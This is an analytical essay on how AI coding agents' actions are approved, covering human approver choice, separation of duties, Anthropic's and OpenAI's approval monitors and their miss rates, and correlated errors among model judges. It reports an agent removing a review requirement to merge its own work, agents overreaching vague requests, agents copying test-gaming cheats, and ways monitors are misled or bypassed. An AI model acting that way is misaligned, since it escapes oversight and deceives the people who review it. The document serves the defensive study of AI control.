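Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, but for a human approver, smaller steps mean more requests and more authorization fatigue. They also discuss a proposal to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers an action's simulated results before they judge it. A colleague who saw a simulated customer use an expired discount code would be much harder to fool. But the judgment would then depend on outcomes, which was enough to bring back multi-step cheating in the loan experiment.

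## How can the choice of approver be kept out of the agent's hands?

An agent that has no say in who reviews its work gains nothing from knowing which colleague is lenient. Businesses used separation of duties to deal with a similar problem among their staff long before computers. One person orders goods, another records their arrival and a third pays the invoice. Someone who did all three jobs could order from an invented supplier and pocket the payment, but when the jobs are separated, at least two people would have to cheat together.

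Computer security had adopted the idea by 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included a version of it in their principles for protecting information and compared it to a lock that needs two keys. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson made it central to their security model for businesses, which they thought had more to fear from fraud and error than from leaked secrets. They acknowledged that it fails when people conspire, and suggested choosing the people for a task at random so that a cheat can't count on a willing partner.

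One developer can run several agents under different accounts, so a system that counts accounts may record a separate author and reviewer when only one person has made any decisions.

### Who may approve Copilot's work?

GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, but an agent with its own account would weaken that rule. The agent would be the author, so the engineer who requested the change could approve it without anyone else reviewing it.

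GitHub lets the person who asks Copilot for a change approve it, but doesn't count that approval toward the required number. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* puts this more strongly, stating that the requester "can't approve it". The difference matters in projects that require no approvals, because GitHub's rule has no effect there.

Codex and Claude Code sometimes open pull requests through the developer's own account, so the ordinary ban on self-approval in effect stops that developer from approving the agent's work. If a company gives the agent a separate account, it may need to add its own rule that the person who requested the work can't approve it.

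Reviewers also need protection from late edits. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could add dangerous code after approval, just before a merge. Projects can have GitHub cancel approvals when new code arrives, or require someone other than the person who made the latest change to approve it. GitHub's *About protected branches* recommends cancelling approvals if a project is worried about such "hijacked" pull requests.

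The choice of approver became more important in March 2026, when GitHub began letting people ask Copilot to change an existing pull request directly. Previously, Copilot opened a separate pull request, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026). A reviewer can now ask for a small fix and receive new code in a pull request they have already read. The safest approver for the new code would be someone who didn't ask for the fix.

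The details of approval rules are easy to get wrong. GitHub used to combine approvals from different pull requests, which let users merge code into a protected part of a project without an approved pull request. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced the end of that practice.

These rules don't help if the agent can change them. One agent in Transluce's logs had permission to edit the project's settings, and used it to remove a review requirement, merge its own work and then restore the requirement. The automatic checks need protection too, because the files that define them are part of the project. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in those files, and by default it doesn't run the checks on Copilot's changes until a person allows it.

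Administrators can now also let Copilot act as an approver. GitHub's announcement is unclear on whether Copilot may approve changes that its own coding agent wrote, so administrators should find out before turning the option on.

### A standard that counts people

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that lets software producers show how well they protect their code. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels for managing changes. Level 4 requires at least two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected part of the project. A trusted person is a human the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so an agent can't be one, however reliable it is.

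The two people can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. On a strict reading, a change written by an agent needs two human reviewers. GitHub's rule for Copilot is less strict. If a project requires one approval, an engineer other than the one who requested the change must approve it, but the requester need not have read it.

Under SLSA, people without that authorization may propose changes and comment on them but may not approve them. Under this rule, the fake engineer who vouched for the malware in AISI's test could still have argued for it, but her endorsement would not have counted as approval.

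Under Level 4 of SLSA, an organization may let a "trusted robot" merge changes without two reviewers. A trusted robot is an automated program that the organization authorizes to act in defined situations, such as moving code between projects. SLSA requires that no single party can influence the robot's identity or code. A general coding agent fits this exception poorly because, even if its software is secure, one user's instructions or text an outsider has planted in a file can change what it does.

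SLSA also addresses rules that are turned off briefly. From Level 3, an organization has to show that it has enforced its controls continuously. If it turns one off and someone adds code before it is turned back on, the record of continuous enforcement starts again from a later version. Anyone who checked that record would see the interruption, even if the project's settings had since been restored.

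### How much does a second approver add?

Suppose a change goes live only if two approvers both approve it, and each misses a share *m* of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, a share *m*² of harmful changes goes live. If each approver misses 30%, then 9% go live.

Two engineers who read the same misleading description will often make the same mistake, however. Correlation, *r*, measures this tendency. It is 0 if one approver's mistakes are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if both always miss the same changes. In general:

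**share both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)**

To see why, we can score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The product of the two approvers' scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the share that both miss. That average equals the product of their separate averages, *m*², plus their covariance, which is how much more often they miss together than they would if their misses were independent. Each approver's score has variance *m*(1 − *m*), so the covariance is *r* times that.

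| Second approver | Harmful changes both approve, if *m* = 30% |
|---|---|
| Independent (*r* = 0) | 9% |
| Partly dependent (*r* = 0.5) | 19.5% |
| Sockpuppet | 30% |

A sockpuppet approves everything its operator wants, so the outcome depends entirely on the real approver. If the sockpuppet's praise makes the real approver less careful, more than 30% will get through.

At a correlation of 0.5, the second approver misses 65% of the harmful changes the first missed. A single approver who missed 15% of all harmful changes would be a better safeguard than this pair.

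A company can estimate the correlation between two approvers' misses by planting harmful changes as a test. If each approver misses 30 out of 100, including 20 that both miss, the correlation is (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.5. To reduce it, the company could give the approvers different evidence, perhaps by having one read the code while the other tests it on real orders. It could also hide the first approver's decision until the second has decided.

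The choice of a single approver can matter just as much. Suppose half the online shop's engineers miss 10% of harmful changes and the other half miss 50%. Choosing the approver at random gives an average miss rate of 30%. An agent that always asks someone from the lenient half raises it to 50%, even though every approval comes from a real, honest engineer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the party under review can no longer choose its reviewer. Since 1996, the state had required certain polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system's formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same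 factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

Factories still chose and paid their auditors, so a lenient auditor could expect more business. Factories said they paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

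The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to a new arrangement for two years and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Typical fee | About $480 | $900 |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings without warning |
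| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

The researchers also had engineers repeat some readings at factories that had kept the old arrangement, so that they could measure honesty under both. Auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Auditors put 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the permitted amount, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low, while 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

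Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories they had been randomly assigned. So the improvement can't have come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

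Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that lets researchers combine different pollutants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. When the researchers capped a few very high readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

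#### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But it began for everyone in the new arrangement at once, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

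Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some repeat checks. Without those checks, a factory could bribe an auditor it had not chosen.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors to factories in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now makes the assignments, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits a factory. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment and forbid auditors to audit their own earlier work. Factories can also hire auditors themselves to check whether they comply. Experts quoted in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) said the scheme's integrity will depend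 on the auditors' independence.

#### What the shop could copy

The online shop could have software draw a reviewer from the engineers who know the checkout code. If the agent withdraws a request and submits it again, the software should assign the same reviewer. Otherwise, the agent could keep resubmitting until it got someone lenient. The shop could also judge reviewers on the quality of their reviews rather than on how quickly the author's team releases its work, which would be the equivalent of central payment.

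The shop could also have a senior engineer repeat a random 20% of reviews. If a reviewer approved ten harmful changes, the chance that the engineer would recheck at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%.

Gujarat's auditors had a financial reason to misreport, whereas most code reviewers miss problems by accident. Random assignment gives a reviewer less reason to please the author, but it won't make a tired reviewer more attentive. The 80% improvement is good evidence that incentives matter, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much random assignment would improve code review.

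### Scientists who reviewed their own papers

When scientific journals let authors suggest reviewers, an author can end up reviewing his own papers. Journal editors ask researchers in the same field to judge a paper before publication, and many journals invite authors to nominate some of them. In 2012, an editor became suspicious because reviews of papers by Hyung-In Moon, a medicinal-plant researcher in South Korea, often came back within 24 hours. According to Scientific American's *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*, Moon admitted that he had written many of them himself. He had nominated both real and invented scientists, often with email addresses that led to him or his colleagues. Journals retracted 28 of his papers.

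In a larger case, the publisher SAGE found 130 suspicious accounts and retracted 60 papers. For most of those papers, the journal had used only reviewers the authors nominated.

Some publishers responded by no longer asking authors to suggest reviewers. Taylor & Francis stopped in 2016, which annoyed some authors and editors. Bell, Kingori and Mills (2022), in *Scholarly Publishing, Boundary Processes, and the Problem of Fake Peer Reviews*, consider this an overreaction. Bell had edited one of the publisher's journals and found the suggestions useful. The paper cites a count of 319 retractions for fake reviews between 2012 and 2016, from a literature that grows by two to three million papers a year.

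That count includes only discovered frauds, and Moon made his easier to spot by replying so quickly. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* found that compromised review was the most frequent reason for retracting papers about AI.

Authors who can't nominate reviewers may still be able to review their own papers by joining the reviewer pool under another name. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes 94 fake reviewer profiles that investigators found at AI conferences. Researchers had volunteered as reviewers under other scientists' names, tried to get their own papers assigned to those profiles, and then given the papers favorable reviews.

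All 94 profiles had verified email addresses, 92 of them at reputable universities. In many cases, the researcher had used a university's email system to create an address that resembled someone else's name. Verification confirmed that the reviewer controlled the address, but not who the reviewer was.

A random draw limits this kind of fraud but can't eliminate it. If one reviewer profile in 100 is a fake controlled by the author, a paper with three randomly chosen reviewers has about a 3% chance of getting at least one fake. An author who can steer papers toward that profile will succeed far more often. A company's reviewer pool needs both a reliable list of members and a draw that authors can't influence.

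### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

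These duties concern what the overseer can do, and they don't include a general ban on a system influencing who oversees it. They require two people only for remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

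Requiring two people to check a match doesn't guarantee two independent judgments. The law's introductory text, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows one of them to be the person operating the system, and both can work for the same organization. If they look at the same two blurry photographs under the same pressure to make an arrest, their mistakes may be closely correlated. The law also lets the EU or a member state waive the second check if it considers the check disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

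None of this applies yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start that August. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

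An ordinary coding agent at an online shop would probably not count as high-risk, so a two-person rule would be the shop's choice.

### Projects with only one maintainer

Many open-source projects couldn't follow a two-person rule because only one person maintains them. When a stranger submits a change, there is still some separation because the maintainer who approves it didn't write it. But when the maintainer's own agent writes the code, nobody besides the maintainer can approve it.

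Forcing these projects to find a second maintainer could make them less safe. A tired volunteer with a deadline for finding help would be an easy target for someone like Jia Tan, who gained control of XZ Utils by offering to help.

Such projects would do better to be open about which protections they have. SLSA's Level 2 is meant for organizations of any size and requires a permanent history of changes and reliable evidence of who made each one, but no second reviewer. A company that uses the software could then see that only one person had approved a change and arrange its own review before installing it. Companies that depend on a project could also pay for reviewers, though the maintainer would still need a way to confirm that the reviewers were independent.

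### Contributors who want to stay anonymous

Rules against sockpuppets can also discourage honest people. Some contributors hide their names because of an employer, a government or past harassment, and a project that required passports would lose these contributors.

A project needs to know that the people whose approvals count are separate from the author and from one another, but it doesn't need to identify everyone who proposes code. SLSA's distinction between proposing and approving changes would let an anonymous contributor keep submitting them.

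Even for approvers, a legal name may be less useful than a history that is hard to fake. Shah and colleagues consider verified proof of identity impractical for the thousands of reviewers a large conference needs. They recommend checking that a new reviewer uses the same account that submitted their earlier papers. For newcomers without such a record, they suggest having an established researcher vouch for them and face consequences if they cheat.

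These checks work better against a sudden crowd of new accounts than against a patient attacker. Jia Tan had a long record of useful work, and the project's maintainer would probably have vouched for him. Agents can also build a record of accepted changes in days, so a project should consider an account's age and who knows the person behind it, as well as how much code the account has contributed.

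### Independent reviewers may know less

The colleague an agent chooses may be the one who knows the code best. Journals likewise ask authors to suggest reviewers because editors can struggle to find experts in a narrow field. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time when an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business.

Suppose the shop's checkout expert misses 20% of harmful changes and a randomly chosen engineer misses 40%. If the shop can have only one reviewer, it should use the expert, unless the agent can mislead or wear down the expert more easily than anyone else. If it can use both and their mistakes are independent, 8% of harmful changes will get past them.

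Some journals already combine authors' suggestions with their own choice of reviewers. Natalie Ridgeway of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises publishers, told *Nature* that editors should never rely only on an author's preferred reviewer. An editor of *Osteoporosis International* said authors had nominated relatives and their own students, so the journal often uses authors' suggestions to decide whom *not* to ask. If its editors don't know the people an author suggests, the journal requires at least one reviewer it has found itself.

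An agent could make suggestions on similar terms. It could tell the shop's system that a change affects discounts and payments, and the system could then choose an approver who understands both. The agent's description would still influence the choice, so the system should check that description against the files the agent edited.

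## Can another AI model do the approving?

Even a well-chosen human approver gets tired, and most of an agent's actions are too small to be worth a colleague's time. A model can check every action. Anthropic's approval classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the company's paid testers, doing far better than the testers did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and in other tests the classifier's miss rate has ranged from about 6% to 81%, depending on who chose the cases and what they counted as dangerous.

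Many people now rely on it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that Claude Code now uses the classifier by default on every plan, after individual and team plans got it in August. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

### Which actions the classifier checks

Claude Code sorts an agent's actions before sending any to the classifier. As Anthropic explained in March 2026, the program allows actions that only read, such as searching files, and actions that the user's narrow rules permit. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because people can review those edits later in the project's history. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

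The agent at the online shop removed the discount check by editing the project's own code, so the classifier would never have evaluated that change. The shop would still have depended on whoever reviewed the pull request. The classifier does help protect that review. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) lists two relevant actions that the classifier blocks: merging an unapproved pull request and an agent approving its own.

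The classifier works in two stages. The first, instructed to block if in doubt, gives a single yes or no. Most actions pass and go ahead. If the first stage blocks an action, the second looks at the same information and reasons through it before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user.

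When an agent delegates part of its job to a second agent, its instructions appear where a user's message normally would, so anything it asks for looks as if the user authorized it. An agent could manufacture approval this way without meaning to. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates, while the request can still be identified as coming from that agent.

### What the classifier doesn't read

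Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier. It also hides tool results, such as the contents of web pages and files, because an outsider may have planted instructions in them.

Anthropic tried adding both back, and the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced it. When the company removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

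Hiding tool results from the classifier limits what it can check. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up, and it can't look up who owns the job.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and normally blocks internet access. OpenAI built Auto-review to consider only the agent's requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

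The reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and it receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees tool results and the agent's visible progress messages, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, so it could find out who owns a job. But this access gives misleading text more ways to reach it, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands.

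A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of the exact action. This limit is a form of binding, and it stops one impatient click from authorizing a series of similar actions. The reviewer may still refuse the retry if OpenAI's policy forbids that kind of action.

Auto-review missed 9.7% of the overeager actions in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI invented those cases, so the figure isn't comparable with results on real ones. The company also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. That is good evidence that it rarely interrupts people, but if the users were approving out of habit, agreeing with them is little evidence of safety.

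Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a scheming model, which could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Mistaking a remark for consent

Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
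|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has stopped, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. Without it, the classifier would have interrupted about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions instead of about 40.

The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward. If the classifier overlooks the same things people do, the true rate is higher.

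In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user said to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to overwrite the project's history, which the user had not mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

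A person can make the same mistake, but if unsure, they can ask the user what "clean up" meant. The classifier has to infer the meaning from the conversation so far.

### Later results from Anthropic

In a two-week project that Anthropic described in August, the safety company Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of all the attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

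Anthropic had seen some of those attacks, so the set that Apollo kept back is a better test. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. If the original missed 12 in 100 attacks, the improved version would miss about 8, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude unprompted, and the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary work.

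In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the classifier on. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off. Auto-review had a clearer effect. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, in a version that OpenAI has since updated.

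#### Flagged sessions

The comparison closest to real use is between flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, a level equivalent to deleting rows from a live database. The rate was lower with the classifier at every severity level Anthropic checked.

The sessions took place in May and June 2026, on accounts that had agreed to share data. A difference in flagging rates alone could create such a gap. Suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, and the safety systems flagged all of them. Suppose they also flagged enough harmless sessions to bring the totals to 160 in manual mode and 400 with the classifier, perhaps because agents left alone for hours do more that looks suspicious. The rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would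 then be 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

The lower rate per session could also understate the benefit, because sessions with the classifier tend to be longer, which gives an agent more time to do harm. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how many sessions it flagged in each mode and how many there were in total.

### Why one test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier in April with AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when someone else's job has the same ticket number.

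The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something the user had not authorized. Claude Code allowed 115 of those:

| | Changes attempted | Unauthorized | Unauthorized but allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits inside the project | 93 | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Changes the classifier checked | 160 | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All changes | 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The file edits account for some of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%. AmPermBench kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual tool for removing an item, it often edited the list instead, and Claude Code allowed the edit without running the classifier. Anthropic allows such edits because people can review them later. That makes sense for source code, but later review is little help when an edit immediately changes a running system.

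Leaving out the file edits lowers the miss rate only to 70.3%, so most of the gap comes from the tasks and the definition of a miss. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They counted a change as unauthorized if its target fell outside the ticket, owner or environment in the request, however little damage it did. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions somebody had found objectionable in real work. Canceling a colleague's unimportant test job would count as a miss in AmPermBench, but people at Anthropic might never have noticed it.

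The classifier was also poorly equipped for these tasks, because it couldn't see the tool results that showed who owned what. Ji and colleagues suspect that it judged actions by their scale. It missed 94.4% of unauthorized changes when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range, though differences between the tasks explain part of this gap.

It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorized changes it checked. Because it allowed 70% of unauthorized changes and 68% of authorized ones, its approval gave no information about whether a change was authorized. By contrast, an approver with Anthropic's March results allows 17% of dangerous actions and 99.6% of safe ones, so its approval cuts the odds that an action is dangerous by about five-sixths.

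Ji and colleagues are right that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. A company whose engineers give precise instructions may get close to the 17%, while one whose engineers say "clean up the old jobs" on a shared system may do much worse. The 81% is also specific to one agent model, simulated systems and the classifier as it was in April. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, including what unsaved work a command would discard.

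### Showing the approver what a command does

A classifier, like a person, may also approve a command without identifying what the program it runs will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one, the program also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone.

Caper's developers tested Claude Code's approval system with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier, and harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. When they replaced that system with Caper, keeping the same agent and approver model, harm occurred in 6.9%. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives the approver a short report of what changed, and discards the changes if the approver refuses.

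Making the approver stricter did not replace the report. Without the report, the researchers' own approver stopped more of the harmful commands but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them. Producing the report added about half a second for each command the approver allowed.

A trial run can't undo an email or a payment, so Caper cuts off the network while it tests a command. It also observes the command only once, and some programs behave differently the next time. The rates come from tasks built around hidden harm, and Anthropic's own classifier model might have done better or worse than the model that replaced it. But only the approval system changed, so the experiment is strong evidence that the information an approver has can matter more than which model it is.

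### Do different models make different mistakes?

A company might ask several models to vote so that it doesn't rely on one model's judgment, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

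This kind of agreement distorts a model's judgment of other models. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that all nine of their judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

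The models in both studies are old now, but newer work points the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, *r*, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

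**independent votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × *r*)**

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their combined vote was barely more accurate than the best single judge on one set of questions and less accurate on two others.

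In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. An approval gate could therefore let any one model stop an action instead of following the majority, but every model added would also stop some safe actions.

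None of these studies tested approval decisions, so the correlation for an approval classifier may be quite different. If two classifiers each missed 17% of dangerous actions and their errors had Kohli's correlation, about 8% of dangerous actions would get past both, by the formula in the previous section. That is better than the 17% that would get past one classifier, but much worse than the 3% that would get past two independent ones.

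#### When one company trains both

Anthropic's classifier ran on a Claude model in March, and OpenAI's reviewer on a GPT model, so each company had trained both the agent and its approver. Hiding the agent's explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier, but it doesn't help if both models have learned to interpret "clean up the PR" too broadly. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that two models are more likely to share a misreading if they come from the same company, though the difference they found was modest.

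The company also decides what counts as a mistake, and it has commercial reasons to prefer an approver that seldom interrupts. Anthropic promotes its classifier partly by reporting that business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests. If a company rewarded its agent for getting past the classifier, the agent might learn to evade it, as the block-moving agent learned to evade a tampering detector.

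There are good arguments on the other side. The company that makes an agent has the best records of how the agent goes wrong, and Anthropic drew on its own incident log to design the classifier. A model can also behave differently in a separate role. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval gate as another obstacle, while a reviewer only has to make the decision.

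An outside approver is technically possible, since Wu, Chen and colleagues used an OpenAI model to check an agent built on a Chinese model. A company that can't arrange one could still have outsiders choose the test cases, as Apollo did, and publish the results.

### When an approved cheat spreads

A mistaken approval can do more damage when other agents can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Cheating included writing code that returned the faulty test's expected answer.

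When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each teammate's submissions. An automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheat showed other agents how to pass, but the label marking it as accepted also made them more likely to copy it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 82% still cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason, much as Anthropic's classifier had treated an earlier approval as permission for a new action.

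In another experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic check with a reviewer that read the code and ran on the same model as the workers. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so a model that often cheats as a worker can still be a strict reviewer, at least when the cheat is visible in the code. But its rejections didn't stop the cheating from spreading. Of the workers that then saw the cheat in the record, 34% cheated anyway, although nearly every copy was marked as rejected.

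The tasks made cheating unusually tempting, because no honest solution could earn acceptance, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help. A company could also give each new agent only the work it needs, without a record of earlier agents' accepted cheats.

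### What should people still approve?

One view is that people should approve plans and set limits, and leave individual actions to software. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a working system in which people decide what the product should do, approve specific versions of the plan and the tests, and judge whether the effects on the live product are acceptable. They don't approve each command. This approach fits the evidence that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. The system's designers did not measure how much time or effort it saves.

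Limits on what an agent can access or do can also reduce the need for approval. When a reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but wants more independent evidence. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

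The other position is that people should always review the most dangerous actions themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) would let an agent restart services without asking but require fresh confirmation whenever it wants to delete a branch or overwrite a project's history. A good record doesn't change this, because hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that the agent can safely replace passwords. Anthropic partly agrees, recommending that users carefully review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on the classifier.

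Supporters of the first position can point out that people seldom review carefully, as Anthropic's paid testers showed. Supporters of the second can answer that a harmful command may not appear in any plan, and that the testers faced a stream of routine prompts. Someone who gets three requests a week, each about a live database, has more time to read them. None of these studies tested whether people then do much better, and the research on rare targets gives reason to doubt it.

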